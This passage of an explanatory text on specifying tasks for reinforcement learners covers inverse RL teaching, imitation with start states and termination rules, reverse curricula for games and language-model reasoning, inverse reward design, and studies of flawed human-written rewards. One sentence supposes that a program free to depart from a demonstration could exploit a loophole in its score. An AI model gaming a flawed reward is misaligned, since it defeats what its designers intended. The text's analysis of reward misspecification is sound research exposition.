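This can stop the program much too early. On our floor, north and east are equally good first moves from the south-west corner. If the recordings include both, the learner infers that the two moves have equal value. Almost no randomly drawn weights satisfy an exact equality, so the count drops to zero and the program stops, even though infinitely many rewards may still fit.

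Brown and Niekum's alternative works directly with Ng and Russell's inequalities.

1. Calculate the best policy for the teacher's reward, and list the inequalities it implies.
2. Remove any that follow from the others.
3. Generate a run of the best policy from each possible start state, and note which inequalities it establishes.
4. Keep choosing the run that establishes the most new inequalities, until none are left.

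Finding the smallest possible set of runs is hard, but a greedy choice of the same number of runs covers at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of what that set covers.

Brown and Niekum compared the two approaches on 20 random grids of 81 cells, where the reward depended on eight features. Each trace was a single move. They ran Cakmak and Lopes's method with different numbers of random weights.

| Method | Moves chosen | States where the learner then acted wrongly | Computing time |
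|---|---|---|---|
| Cakmak and Lopes, 100,000 weights | 5.2 | 31.4% | 9 minutes |
| Cakmak and Lopes, 10 million weights | 8.5 | 18.6% | 2.9 hours |
| Brown and Niekum | 17.2 | 0.7% | 1 second |

About 17 well-chosen moves were therefore enough to teach almost perfect behaviour in all 81 cells. A human teacher would probably need more, because the teaching program already had the reward and the best policy and made no mistakes in its demonstrations. The learner also had a model of how the environment worked and a list of the eight features that could matter.

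If the teacher can't work out which examples would help most, the learner can ask. Brown and Niekum tested several ways of choosing questions on 100 random grids, using their own method as a benchmark for what an ideal teacher could achieve. Asking about the state where the learner was least sure what to do ended up no better than asking at random. Asking about the state where the learner's current guess risked the greatest loss worked best and came close to the benchmark.

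### Showing and doing

Teachers also choose which examples to show. According to Brown and Niekum, Ho and colleagues found in 2016 that people behave differently when teaching a task than when simply doing it. On the six-cell grid, someone just trying to leave would start from wherever they happened to be, but a good teacher would start at the top right, where the detour shows how bad the grey cell is.

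Most inverse reinforcement learning algorithms ignore this difference and treat every recording as a random sample of the demonstrator's behaviour. Brown and Niekum designed one that assumes it is being taught. It scores a possible reward R by how well R explains the recorded actions, and multiplies this by

$$e^{-\lambda \cdot \text{gap}(R)}$$

The gap measures the difference in informativeness between the recordings and those an ideal teacher of R would have chosen. The number λ is the learner's confidence that it is being taught, and at λ = 0 the method is the same as the ordinary one.

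In one example, a robot moves along a row of orange, white and black cells, and the teacher records one run. Several reward functions explain the run equally well, including one in which black is always the best colour. But a teacher who wanted to convey a preference for black would have started at the far left and gone to the far right. This teacher chose a different run, so the learner concludes that orange and black are equally good and that both are better than white.

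In a simulated ball-sorting task with 50 random sets of preferences, this learner needed fewer demonstrations than the ordinary one. A program chose the demonstrations to be as informative as possible, so the test shows what a learner can gain from an ideal teacher. Human teachers will be less consistent. If the person in the recording was just doing the job, the fact that they didn't start at the far left is no evidence about black, and a learner with a high λ will draw the wrong conclusion.

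## Can one kind of information make up for what another leaves out?

A recording of a backflip shows where every limb should be at every moment, but not what forces to apply, how to rescue a bad take-off or what to do after a fall. In *DeepMimic*, Peng, Abbeel and colleagues (2018) taught simulated characters backflips and more than twenty other skills by combining recordings with a reward, a choice of start states and a termination rule. They also removed the choice of start states and the termination rule one at a time, which shows what each added.

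### Learning a backflip from a recording

The clips lasted about half a second to five seconds and contained only poses, so the character had no recorded actions to copy. Peng and colleagues instead rewarded it at every step for resembling the clip:

$$r_{\text{imitation}} = 0.65\,r_{\text{pose}} + 0.1\,r_{\text{velocity}} + 0.15\,r_{\text{hands and feet}} + 0.1\,r_{\text{centre of mass}}$$

Each term is 1 for a perfect match and falls towards 0 as the error grows. For example, the term for hands and feet is e^(−40d), where d is the sum of their squared distances, in metres, from where they should be. A single hand 10 centimetres out of place lowers the term to 0.67, and 30 centimetres lowers it to 0.03.

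The recording also supplied the start states. Each episode began at a random moment of the clip, so some began in mid-air, mid-flip. A character that always starts on the ground has little reason to jump, because until it can land, jumping earns less reward than standing still. It also can't learn that a full rotation earns a high reward until it has completed one.

An episode ended early if the character's torso or head touched the ground. Because all the imitation rewards were positive, a character that fell lost the reward it could have earned in the rest of the episode. Ending the episode early also kept the training data from filling up with characters struggling on the floor.

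The table shows the trained characters' returns on a scale with a maximum of 1. In these tests, every character started from the same state, and a fall didn't end the episode.

| Skill | Full method | Fixed start state in training | No termination after a fall in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backflip | 0.791 | 0.730 | 0.379 |
| Sideflip | 0.823 | 0.717 | 0.355 |
| Spinning kick | 0.848 | 0.858 | 0.358 |
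| Walk | 0.980 | 0.981 | 0.974 |

Without the termination rule, characters could fall over and mime the motion while lying on the ground, and they still earned some reward for matching the joint angles. Without the varied starts, the character never learned to do a backflip. It made a small backward hop and stayed upright. Its score of 0.730 is misleading because it makes removing the varied starts seem to matter much less than removing the termination rule. Most of the figures come from a single training run, though Peng and colleagues saw the same behaviour in repeated runs.

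The reward function was the same in every column and always gave a full backflip more reward than a hop, so a teacher who checked only that function would have found nothing wrong with it.

Some characters had to perform a task as well as imitate a motion. Their reward was 0.7 times the imitation reward plus 0.3 times a task reward, such as one for hitting a target with a ball. The table shows how often they succeeded in 100 trials.

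| Task | Both rewards | Imitation only | Task only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hit a target with a spinning kick | 99% | 19% | 55% |
| Hit a target with a thrown ball | 75% | 5% | 93% |

A simulated character trained only to imitate a recording of a pitcher's throw nearly always missed the target, because the recording contains no information about where the target is. Training on the task reward alone produced the most hits, but the character ran towards the target carrying the ball instead of throwing it. The recording supplied the requirement to throw, which the task reward left out.

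### From simulated characters to robots

Researchers now train real humanoid robots in much the same way, with changes to both the starts and the terminations. In *BeyondMimic*, Liao, Truong and colleagues (2025) trained a robot on recordings about three minutes long. Uniformly random starts give too much practice on the easy parts of such recordings, so the researchers divided each recording into one-second pieces and started more episodes in and just before the pieces where the robot tended to fail. They compared the two methods on three long recordings. With uniform starts, training failed on all three even after 30,000 rounds, because the robot got stuck at a cartwheel, a spinning jump or a balance. With the adjusted starts, the robot completed all three within 10,000 rounds.

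*SONIC* (Luo, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) scaled this up to more than 100 million frames of human motion, again with extra practice on the parts that failed most. The robot completed 123 of 124 motions in the real world. *OmniTrack* (2026) also limits how much failures can change any part's share of practice, so that the robot still trains on the easy parts.

However, *ViBe* (2026) found that robots whose training episodes started at any point in the motion could become good at short segments without being able to complete the whole motion. Its training method therefore narrows the range of starting points until every episode begins at the first frame. A teacher who wants the whole motion has to make sure the learner eventually practises it from the beginning.

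The termination rule has changed more fundamentally. Peng and colleagues ended an episode when the character fell, so one that stumbled could recover in its own way. Many newer systems also end the episode when the robot strays too far from the recording. In *InterMimicGen* (2026), which covers 16,059 motions with objects, an episode ends if the object or any part of the body other than the hands is more than half a metre from where it should be. *From Language to Locomotion* (2025) starts with a tolerance of 1.5 metres and tightens it as the robot improves. *HuMBLE* (2026) adds limits on how hard the robot hits the ground and on collisions between its own limbs, which could not be worked out from a recording of a person.

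A rule against straying speeds up learning, but it also requires the robot to follow the recording more closely. A robot that finds a better route 60 centimetres from the recorded one loses the rest of its reward. *Generalizing from References using a Multi-Task Reference and Goal-Driven RL Framework* (2026) limits the recording's influence by training on two tasks together. Episodes in the imitation task start close to the recording. The second task draws both the start and the goal from a much wider range, so the robot has to adapt the recorded skill to situations the recording doesn't cover.

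Information missing from an example trace can also make other parts of the task harder to specify. *DeVI* (2026) teaches simulated hands from artificially generated videos, which don't provide an object's full position and orientation. A simulator needs that information to place the object, so starting an episode in the middle of the video is difficult. The method can still end an episode when the object drifts too far from its place in the image, because that test needs only the object's two-dimensional position.

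### Starting near the end of a recording

A recording can also help a learner that isn't meant to imitate it. In *Learning Montezuma's Revenge from a Single Demonstration*, Salimans and Chen (2018) used one recording to train a program on an Atari game in which the player explores rooms full of traps. A player that acts at random earns a reward only about once in half a million steps.

The researchers recorded one game of about 15 minutes, using a tool that let them rewind and correct mistakes. Training started near the end of this recording. Whenever at least 20% of attempts matched or beat the demonstrator's score from that point on, the starting point moved a little earlier, until the program was playing from the beginning.

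Their toy example is a cliff of N states, where any wrong action makes the learner fall and start again. As in Kakade and Langford's row of states, only the far end gives a reward. Random play takes exponentially long to reach it, around a million steps for 20 states. If the start moves back from the end one state at a time, the learner needs to find only one new action at each stage. The total number of steps then grows with N², or about 400 steps for 20 states.

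Unlike a reverse curriculum built from random actions, this method also works for tasks with irreversible steps, because someone has already performed those steps in the forward direction. The teacher must still be able to put the learner into any recorded state.

The trained program scored 74,500, more than the 71,500 in the recording. It collected extra diamonds and used a key that reappears after a while, which Salimans and Chen hadn't known about. The best earlier program in their comparison, which learned by imitating YouTube videos, had scored 41,098. The recording was only guidance here, since the game's score defined success.

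The skill was brittle, however. When the game repeated the program's previous action a quarter of the time, the average score fell to about 10,000. The method also worked much less well on two other games, Gravitar and Pitfall. The program had practised one particular playthrough from start to finish, with little variety around that path.

### Starting from part of a solution

Language models have the same difficulty with long problems. If a solution has ten steps and the model gets each one right half the time, it solves the whole problem about once in a thousand attempts. Common training methods compare each attempt at a problem with the average of several others, so the model learns nothing if every attempt fails. Qu, Setlur and colleagues (2026) found in *POPE* that a small model failed all 32 attempts on more than half the problems in a standard mathematics training set.

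A teacher can help by supplying the first part of a correct solution and letting the model finish it. *Training Large Language Models for Reasoning through Reverse Curriculum Reinforcement Learning* (2024) moved the starting point from the end of a worked solution back to the beginning, and this method beat ordinary reinforcement learning by an average of 4.1 points on eight tasks. *IRIS* (2026) applies a similar schedule to mathematics in several languages, removing one step of the solution at a time.

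In *RL for Reasoning by Adaptively Revealing Rationales*, Amani, Lotfi and colleagues (2025) adjust how much of each problem's solution the model sees, showing more after poor results on that problem and less after good ones. They tested this on an artificial puzzle with 16 linked steps, where guessing succeeds once in 65,536 attempts. Imitating 1,024 solved examples and then practising with rewards taught the model only the format of an answer. With partial solutions, it learned the puzzle in under 700 rounds. But the method did not help models already trained extensively on similar problems.

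Kakade and Langford's warning about restarts applies here too, because practising from new starting points could change which policy is best. Setlur, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reuse your FLOPs*, prove that the best policy stays the same if every recorded solution is correct and the model can produce all of them. A model that always produced those solutions would get full marks on both the original problems and the partly solved ones, so any model with the highest total must also get full marks on the original problems. The argument fails if the model can't represent all the solutions at once, because it may then have to do worse on one kind of problem to do better on the other.

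In the experiments, the model practised on both full problems and partly solved ones. On hard training problems, it reached more than three times the accuracy of a model that had first imitated the same solutions and then practised. It matched that model's best result with half as much computing, even counting the computing used to find the solutions. Training on partly solved problems alone also improved performance on the full ones. When the opening of a solution used a poor strategy, the model could learn to reject that strategy.

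Surprisingly, the solutions in the main experiment came from the model itself. The researchers sampled answers to each problem until one was correct, then used its opening as a starting point. This gave the model no new information about the task, since the verifier already defined success. The recordings only saved the model from having to find a correct solution again by luck.

Qu and colleagues used human solutions instead, and told the model to build on them. On competition problems, up to 58% of the trained model's first attempts were correct, compared with 48% before training. Some of that gain could have come from ordinary practice. They also found that mixing easy problems with hard ones didn't help, because the model mainly improved on problems it could already solve. *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?* (2025) reports the opposite, that easier examples got learning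 started. The results may differ because of how closely the easy problems resembled the hard ones, since Qu and colleagues found that a related easy problem did less harm than an unrelated one.

A teacher can also build the worked solution into the reward. *Long-Horizon Language Model Reinforcement Learning via Progressive Point Matching* (2026) divides the solution into intermediate results and gives the model partial credit for reaching them. A model that reaches the answer by another route would miss some of these results, so any correct answer earns full credit. The best policies are then the same as with a reward for correct answers alone.

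### Showing only the result

Sometimes a teacher can show what a finished task looks like but not how to do it. Eysenbach, Levine and Salakhutdinov (2021), in *Replacing Rewards with Examples*, gave a simulated robot arm 200 examples of successful states, such as an open drawer, but no rewards or recorded runs. Someone could make such examples by opening the drawer by hand, or find them on the internet.

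Like a termination condition, these examples identify finished states, but they include only successes, whereas a termination condition classifies every state as finished or unfinished. Each example also resembles a trace with only its final state kept.

The learner trains a classifier to estimate how likely each action is to lead to success later. For successful states, the training target is 1. For any other state, the target is based on the classifier's own estimate for the next state, much as a learner bootstraps from the next state's value. If C is the classifier's output, the ratio C/(1 − C) serves as the value. With a discount factor of 0.9, a state just before one with a ratio of 1 gets a ratio of 0.9, and the state before that gets 0.81. The robot then chooses actions with high ratios.

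In tests on seven simulated tasks, this method did better than earlier ones that first inferred a reward function. It learned to hammer in a nail and to pick objects from a bin, where none of the others made any progress. It could also reach for objects of sizes that weren't in the examples, so it hadn't just memorised them.

But examples of success don't show how often each kind of attempt succeeds. Suppose 150 of the 200 examples show objects on a high shelf and 50 show them on a low one. The person could have produced these examples by trying the high shelf 300 times and the low one 50 times, in which case the high shelf worked half the time and the low one always did. They could also have produced the same examples by trying the high shelf 150 times and the low one 100 times, in which case the high shelf always worked and the low one worked half the time.

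Eysenbach and colleagues' standard method assumes that the person visited states as often as the robot does. Under this assumption, a robot that works mostly near the floor would overrate the high shelf, because it rarely gets there but sees many examples of it. They also analyse a cautious version that assumes the least favourable visiting pattern. The best policy in that case reaches many of the examples instead of only the easiest, so it still works if some are mislabelled.

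Showing only the result also leaves out how to get there. A robot can't learn from a picture of coffee on a desk that it should keep off the decorations. Eysenbach and colleagues tried giving the method complete recordings instead, but it failed, presumably because it treats every state it receives as a success, including the first moments of a run.

### Treating a written reward as evidence

So far, the teacher has filled gaps by adding information, but a learner can also reconsider the information it already has. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) starts from the observation that people write a reward function with particular situations in mind, so the function is good evidence of what they want only in those situations.

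In one example, an engineer called Alice wants a robot to reach a target quickly and to prefer dirt paths to grass. She tests her reward on maps of dirt and grass, where it works well. The robot then has to cross an area with lava, which she never considered.

Suppose Alice's reward is −1 for each cell of dirt, −3 for grass and, because she never thought about it, 0 for lava. In the new area, one route crosses ten cells of dirt. A shorter one crosses four cells of dirt and two of lava. A robot that takes the reward literally scores the first route −10 and the second −4, so it chooses the route through the lava.

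Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' robot asks which true rewards could have led Alice to write what she wrote. They assume that she is more likely to choose a written reward if it produces behaviour she truly likes in the training environment. If w̃ is the written reward and w* the true one, the probability of her choice is proportional to

$$\exp\left(\beta \, w^* \cdot \tilde\phi\right)$$

φ̃ is the average amount of each feature, such as cells of grass, that a robot following the written reward would encounter in training, and β measures how good Alice is at designing rewards. The training maps have no lava, so the lava entry in φ̃ is 0. Multiplying it by any true weight gives 0, so Alice's choice of reward is no evidence about lava's true weight.

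If the robot begins with three equally likely values for a cell of lava, it still considers them equally likely after reading Alice's reward:

| True value of a lava cell | Route with lava | Dirt route |
|---|---|---|
| −20 | −44 | −10 |
| 0 | −4 | −10 |
| 20 | 36 | −10 |
| Average | −4 | −10 |

To avoid the lava, the robot has to be cautious as well as uncertain, because the lava route still looks better on average. If it compares the worst cases, −44 through the lava and −10 around it, it goes around.

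The same reasoning helps when two sensors give matching readings in training but not later. Alice may have put all the weight on one sensor, but putting it on the other would have worked equally well on her maps. In a test where lava gave the same reading as the target on one sensor and the same reading as grass on the other, the cautious robot went to the target that matched on both sensors. It also usually avoided lava when it had only raw sensor readings and no lava detector. It did worse when a classifier first sorted all terrain into dirt, grass or target, because the classifier labelled some of the lava as target.

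The method depends on several assumptions:

- The robot knows which environment Alice had in mind.
- Alice is nearly optimal at designing a reward for that environment.
- The reward is a weighted sum of features, and the robot's range of possibilities includes something close to the true one. If the features were just the red, green and blue values of each cell, there might be no weighted sum that penalised lava correctly.

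*Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) relaxes the last assumption. The written reward is still a weighted sum, but the true reward can take other forms.

The same caution would make the robot avoid a pot of gold, because gold would be as new to it as lava. The method can also lose information that Alice gave on purpose. If she had deliberately written −20 for lava but tested only on maps without any, the formula would give the same result as before, because it depends only on how her reward makes the robot behave in training. A learner should probably give some weight to what a teacher explicitly wrote, even about situations that never came up in testing.

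### Gaps that no channel fills

Setlur and colleagues' result suggests a way to distinguish two kinds of gap. If the teacher has defined success correctly but the learner can't find it, more searching can in principle close the gap, and start states or recordings make the search practical. If the definition of success is incomplete, the learner's attempts can't reveal what is missing, so no amount of practice on its task reward would lead the ball carrier to throw.

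A second channel can fill this other kind of gap only if it contains the missing information, as the recorded pitch did. Alice's training maps didn't show that lava was bad, but they showed that she had never had to find out whether it was, and that was enough to make the robot careful.

Suppose a robot delivers coffee in a house where someone who works nights sleeps during the day. The reward is for delivery, all the recordings come from days when that person was out, and no termination condition involves noise. A robot with a microphone might notice that the sound of someone sleeping is new, and slow down. A robot without one receives the same observations whether or not anyone is asleep, and more recordings from the same days wouldn't help it. Someone has to teach it not to wake the sleeper, perhaps by stopping it the first time it does, and it needs a sensor that can detect whether someone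 is asleep.

### When the channels disagree

Most systems use fixed weights to settle conflicts between kinds of information. In the throwing task, a character that imitates the pitch perfectly but misses still earns at least 0.7 per step, while one that hits the target without resembling the pitch earns about 0.3. This explains why adding the recording lowered the success rate from 93% to 75%. Peng and colleagues used the same weights for every task, so the balance between style and accuracy didn't reflect how much each mattered in a given task.

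Salimans and Chen let their program depart from the recording whenever doing so raised the score. This is sensible when the score is right and the demonstrator is fallible, and it let the program find the extra diamonds. If the score had a loophole, the same freedom would let a program exploit it.

A third option is to treat each kind of information as evidence about what the teacher wants. *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (2018) does this with reward functions. The designer writes a separate one for each training environment, and the robot looks for a true reward that would explain them all. The written rewards can conflict, because each only has to work in its own environment.

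The same approach can combine a reward with a recording. Suppose the written reward doesn't mention a rug, but the recorded run goes round it. Before seeing either, the robot thinks it equally likely that the teacher cares about the rug or doesn't. Suppose a teacher who cares would forget to write it down 30% of the time, and would walk round it 90% of the time. One who doesn't care never mentions it, and walks round it by chance 10% of the time. The probability that the teacher cares is then

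$$\frac{0.3 \times 0.9}{0.3 \times 0.9 + 1 \times 0.1} \approx 0.73$$

If the teacher forgets only 5% of the time, the probability drops to 0.31. So the robot's conclusion depends on how careful the teacher is when writing rewards, and the robot can't learn that from the reward or the recording. The calculation also assumes that the reward and the recording are independent, and they may not be if the same misunderstanding affected both.

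The robot doesn't always have to choose between the reward and the recording. Going round the rug might add only two steps and still lead to the dock, which would satisfy both. If the detour were long, or if no route satisfied both, the robot would do better to ask. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues likewise expect that dealing with wrongly specified objectives will require follow-up questions to the designer, since a cautious robot on its own can only avoid what it doesn't understand.

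## How well do people specify tasks?

How far a learner should trust a written reward depends on how often people get rewards wrong. The few studies that measured this found mistakes in about half of the rewards people wrote. The rate was about the same for beginners and people trained in reinforcement learning, though the two groups had very different tasks.

### Thirty experts and a hungry agent

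In *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023) gave 30 people with training in reinforcement learning an hour to teach an agent to feed itself in a gridworld. Food is in one corner and water in another. The agent is hungry on every step unless it has just eaten, and it can eat only when it isn't thirsty. On each step it has a 10% chance of becoming thirsty, and it stays thirsty until it drinks. The aim is to avoid hunger for as many of an episode's 200 steps as possible.

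Participants chose a learning algorithm, its settings and four rewards, one for each combination of hungry or not and thirsty or not. One correct answer gave a reward of 1 whenever the agent wasn't hungry and 0 otherwise. Every algorithm on offer could learn from those rewards, but 97% of participants added hints of their own.

The reward had to work wherever the food and water were. Booth and colleagues calculated the best policy for each submitted reward and checked whether that policy kept the agent fed as well as the best policy for the simple reward. When food and water were in adjacent corners, 25 of the 30 rewards passed. When they were in opposite corners, only 14 did, so 53% of the experts failed to specify the task.

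The participants were experts only in a loose sense. Most were PhD students, seven were undergraduates, and passing one course that covered the subject in depth was enough to qualify. The layout changed each time a participant trained an agent, and participants tried only about four rewards each, so some may never have seen the hard layout. Inverse reward design is meant to handle this situation.

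### Scoring each step instead of adding them up

One participant reasoned that being neither hungry nor thirsty was best, being both was worst, and not being thirsty was better than not being hungry. The rewards followed that order.

| Condition | Correct reward | Participant's reward |
|---|---|---|
| Hungry and thirsty | 0 | −1 |
| Hungry only | 0 | 0.3 |
| Thirsty only | 1 | −0.35 |
| Neither | 1 | 1 |

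With this reward, the best policy is to stay at the water and keep drinking. A rough sum shows why. Suppose the food is nine steps away and the agent gets thirsty ten steps after leaving the water. It walks nine steps hungry, eats once and walks nine steps back hungry and thirsty:

$$9 \times 0.3 + 1 - 9 \times 1 = -5.3$$

If the agent stays at the water, it gets 0.3 on about nine steps in ten and −1 on the rest, which averages 0.17 per step. The correct reward gives 1 for the trip and 0 for staying. If the food is only three steps away, the agent can eat seven times before it gets thirsty, and the participant's reward for the trip rises to 4.9. So the same four reward values can work in an easy layout even if they fail in a hard one.

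Most participants (83%) described scoring conditions by how good they were, while only 30% mentioned that rewards add up over time. One participant noticed the problem, saying that a positive reward for being hungry but not thirsty was "not the way to go", but still submitted a reward of 0.5 for that condition.

Rewarding an agent for drinking can be harmless if the intended behaviour still earns the most in total. In an endless version of this gridworld, Singh, Lewis and Barto had found that learners did best with rewards of −0.05 for being hungry and thirsty, −0.01 for hungry only, 1 for thirsty only and 0.5 for neither. These rewards also favour drinking while the agent is hungry, but an agent that stays at the water loses 0.01 on every step.

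Booth and colleagues point out that Knox and Stone's untrained trainers also judged each action on its own. Knox has asked whether the word "reward" is part of the problem, since it suggests a judgement of what has just happened. He advises choosing rewards whose sum has an obvious meaning. For example, if the reward is 1 for a win and 0 for everything else, the expected return is the probability of winning.

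### Tuning a reward by trial and error

Booth and colleagues also surveyed 24 practitioners, and 92% had designed their latest reward function by trial and error. They wrote a reward, trained a learner, looked at the result and adjusted the reward. A reward designed this way can end up suited to one learner, which Booth and colleagues call overfitting.

To see how much the learner matters, they tested 5,196 reward functions in the hungry-agent gridworld, changing only the discount factor or the learning rate. One reward function kept the agent fed for about 94,000 of the 400,000 training steps at γ = 0.8, but only about 13,000 at γ = 0.99. When they ranked all the reward functions by performance at each of these discount factors, the correlation between the two rankings was 0.07, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. Most of these reward functions were arbitrary combinations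 of numbers, but the rankings of the 107 written by the human participants also differed greatly between learning algorithms.

Booth and colleagues checked whether any of a participant's earlier rewards would have beaten their final choice under any of three standard algorithms. This was true for 15 of the 22 people (68%) who had tried several rewards and submitted one that worked in the easy layout, which Booth and colleagues report as overfitting. One participant dropped a reward that kept the agent fed for about 28 steps per episode with one algorithm, and instead chose one that kept it fed for 0.2.

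This figure is less worrying than the 53%. An earlier reward counted as better if it gained just four fed steps per 200-step episode with one of the algorithms, and each person had several earlier rewards that could pass this test. Participants also chose their own algorithm, so a reward that suited only that algorithm was reasonable for their task. Such a reward becomes a problem when someone reuses it or uses it to compare algorithms.

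Booth and colleagues recommend writing two reward functions, one that defines the task and one that helps a particular algorithm learn it. A designer can then tune the second without changing what counts as success.

### Driving rewards that prefer a crash

The same mistakes appear in published research. In *Reward (Mis)design for autonomous driving*, Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2023) reviewed 19 papers on reinforcement learning for self-driving cars and studied ten closely. They checked whether each reward function ranked a car that drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination above one that stays parked. They could test nine of the ten this way, and seven of those ranked the crash higher.

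One of the seven came with CARLA, a widely used driving simulator. It gives 1 for each metre of progress and 0.05 for each km/h of added speed. It subtracts 0.00002 for a complete wreck and 2 for being fully in the wrong lane. For a one-kilometre trip at 60 km/h, the totals are:

| | Crash halfway | Stay parked | Arrive safely |
|---|---|---|---|
| Progress | 500 | 0 | 1,000 |
| Added speed | 3 | 0 | 3 |
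| Damage | −0.00002 | 0 | 0 |
| Wrong lane | −2 | 0 | 0 |
| Return | 501 | 0 | 1,003 |

Each line looks sensible on its own, but the progress reward accumulates over hundreds of metres, while the crash penalty applies once. The penalty would have to be at least 501 larger for the parked car to score higher than the one that crashes. On a ten-kilometre trip, it would have to be about 5,000.

A perfect driver would still arrive safely, because that earns the most reward. But a bad driver would also earn more by setting off than by staying parked, however likely it was to crash. Knox and colleagues left out discounting, but including it wouldn't help, because at γ = 0.99 and ten steps a second, a crash 30 seconds away counts for only about 5% of its full penalty.

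### How much risk a reward accepts

The two reward functions that preferred the parked car could still be too tolerant of crashes. To measure this, Knox and colleagues calculated each one's indifference point, which is the probability p of arriving safely at which driving and staying parked are worth the same:

$$G(\text{parked}) = p\,G(\text{arrive}) + (1-p)\,G(\text{crash})$$

The continuity axiom requires such a p to exist.

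Isele and colleagues' reward for crossing an intersection gives −0.01 per step, −10 for a collision and 1 for getting across. Knox and colleagues estimate returns of 0.8 for a successful crossing, −10.1 for a crash and −1 for waiting until time runs out. Then

$$-1 = 0.8p - 10.1(1-p), \qquad p = \frac{9.1}{10.9} \approx 0.83$$

Under this reward, driving therefore scores higher than not driving as long as the car makes more than about five successful crossings per crash. At 20 metres per crossing, that is one crash every 110 metres. Under the stricter of the two reward functions, the threshold is about one crash per kilometre, which Knox and colleagues estimate is 2,000 times the crash rate of drunk 16- and 17-year-olds in the United States. For driving to score higher only when the car is at least as safe as those teenagers, the penalty in Isele and colleagues' reward would have to be about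 180,000 instead of 10.

Designers have a reason to keep the penalty low, because a car that loses 180,000 per crash early in training may learn never to move. Knox and colleagues suggest starting with a small penalty and raising it to its true value as the car improves. Their figures depend on assumed speeds and distances. Also, one of the seven reward functions that scored the crash higher was for a racing game, where real-world safety standards don't apply.

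At least 13 of the 19 reward functions in the review also included hints about how to drive, such as a penalty for changing lanes, which would discourage a car from moving away from an unpredictable pedestrian. Knox and colleagues studied ten papers closely. Eight of these included such hints, and none of the eight separated the hints from the task. Only one of the ten fully described its reward, discount factor, termination conditions and step length. All eight teams that explained how they designed their rewards had used trial and error. *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) likewise concluded that driving researchers pay too little attention to designing the reward.

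### People without training

Rani, Booth and Sreedharan (2025), in *Goals vs. Rewards*, compared two ways for ordinary people to specify a task. Most participants, recruited online, had never taken an AI course. In the main study, 15 people each watched three videos: a robot moving a suitcase, an arm stacking blocks and a self-driving car delivering a passenger. For each video, they wrote a specification meant to produce the same behaviour.

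Participants specified a goal by ticking the facts that should be true at the end. They specified a reward by filling in a grid of scores for taking each action while each fact was true, such as 50 points for ending the task while the robot holds the suitcase. The researchers then ran a planning algorithm on the scores to see whether the resulting behaviour matched the video.

People got far more of the rewards right than the goals, although Rani and colleagues had expected goals to be easier. The most common mistake with goals was to include a condition that was true only partway through the task. For example, a participant would tick "the robot is holding the suitcase" although the robot had put it down by the end, which made the goal impossible. A reward, however, can include points for picking up the suitcase and still lead to the right behaviour.

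Two follow-up studies brought the results closer together. One used videos that showed when facts stopped being true. The other used only the suitcase task and asked people to score facts but not actions. A separate group of 15 people did the reverse task, choosing which of three videos matched a given goal or reward.

| Study | Participants | Goals correct | Rewards correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main study | 15 | 17.8% | 46.7% |
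| Videos showing when facts stop being true | 5 | 73.3% | 66.7% |
| Scores for facts alone | 15 | 66.7% | 66.7% |
| Matching a specification to a video | 15 | 93.3% | 91.1% |

People still strongly preferred specifying goals to specifying rewards. In the main study, 87% found goals easier to specify. Participants took an average of 149 seconds to specify rewards, compared with 82 for goals, and rated rewards as more mentally demanding.

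Rani and colleagues also expected people to leave things out, but participants more often put in too much. Only 8.9% of the rewards in the main study were underspecified, while over a third were correct but contained more scores than necessary. This is weak evidence that people rarely underspecify tasks in practice, because the participants had just watched the whole behaviour they needed to describe. Their world also had only six or seven facts, so they had no chance to forget something out of view.

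### Do beginners really do as well as experts?

Forty-seven percent of the experts' rewards passed the hard test and, by coincidence, the same percentage of the beginners' rewards were correct. The experts' task was harder in several ways, so the matching figures don't show that training makes no difference.

The beginners had to reproduce one short run in a world where nothing was random and the robot couldn't get stuck in a loop. Scoring each step by how good it looks often works there. The experts' agent ran for 200 steps and became thirsty at random, so even a small positive reward for waiting could add up to more than the reward for doing the task. The experts' rewards also had to work in every layout.

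The two groups also had different reasons to add extra rewards. A planning algorithm found the best behaviour for each beginner's scores, so beginners didn't have to worry about whether a learner would find it. The experts had to train a real learner within the hour, and the ten best agents earned a $10 bonus, which encouraged the experts to add hints. Both groups added more rewards than they needed, but the extra rewards did more damage in the experts' task.

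Finally, Booth and colleagues measured experts' specifications against a perfect one, while Rani and colleagues compared rewards with goals. Beginners can do as well with rewards as with goals and still get a third or more of both wrong. These differences are large enough to explain the apparent conflict, but nobody has given experts and beginners the same task, so the effect of training remains unknown.

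### What people mean by a reward

People who reward a learner as it acts don't always use rewards the way the algorithm assumes. In *Reinforcement Learning with Human Teachers*, Thomaz, Hoffman and Breazeal (2006) asked 18 people to teach a simulated robot called Sophie to bake a cake. The participants could send rewards from −1 to 1 at any time, and could click on an object to show what a reward was about. All but one succeeded.

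Many participants used rewards to tell Sophie what to do next. Fifteen of the 18 rewarded an empty bowl or tray while it was still on the shelf. Nothing good had happened to the object yet, so the reward made sense as a suggestion to pick it up but not as praise. Sophie's algorithm treated every reward as praise for what had just happened, so a teacher who meant "use the bowl" was rewarding Sophie for standing in front of the shelf.

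About 70% of the rewards were positive, and most participants already favoured praise in the first quarter of training, before Sophie was doing well. Some thought she would learn better from encouragement. Trainers in Knox and Stone's later work also favoured praise.

Participants also gave more rewards per action as training went on. Several explained that they had realised their feedback was working. But rewards help an algorithm like Sophie's more early in training, when it has learned the least.

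Kaochar and colleagues saw a similar rise when 12 people taught a simulated student, secretly controlled by a person, to find cargo boats with a drone and check them for radiation. The teachers could demonstrate procedures, label examples of objects, or give one to three happy or frowning faces as a reward. They gave 7.5% of their rewards in the first third of a session, 30% in the second and 62.5% in the last. Demonstrations and labelled examples stayed about equally common throughout. People seem to have explained the task in other ways first and then used rewards to correct the details, whereas most reinforcement learning needs a reward from the start. The study doesn't report the total number of rewards, which were the least used of the three methods.

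In an earlier pilot with six pairs of people, teachers typed whatever they liked to a student in a virtual world of blocks. They seldom stated where a procedure began or ended. Instead, they asked a question or told the student to try again, and the student had to infer from this that the procedure was over. Human students can do this, but a reinforcement learner needs explicit start states and termination conditions.

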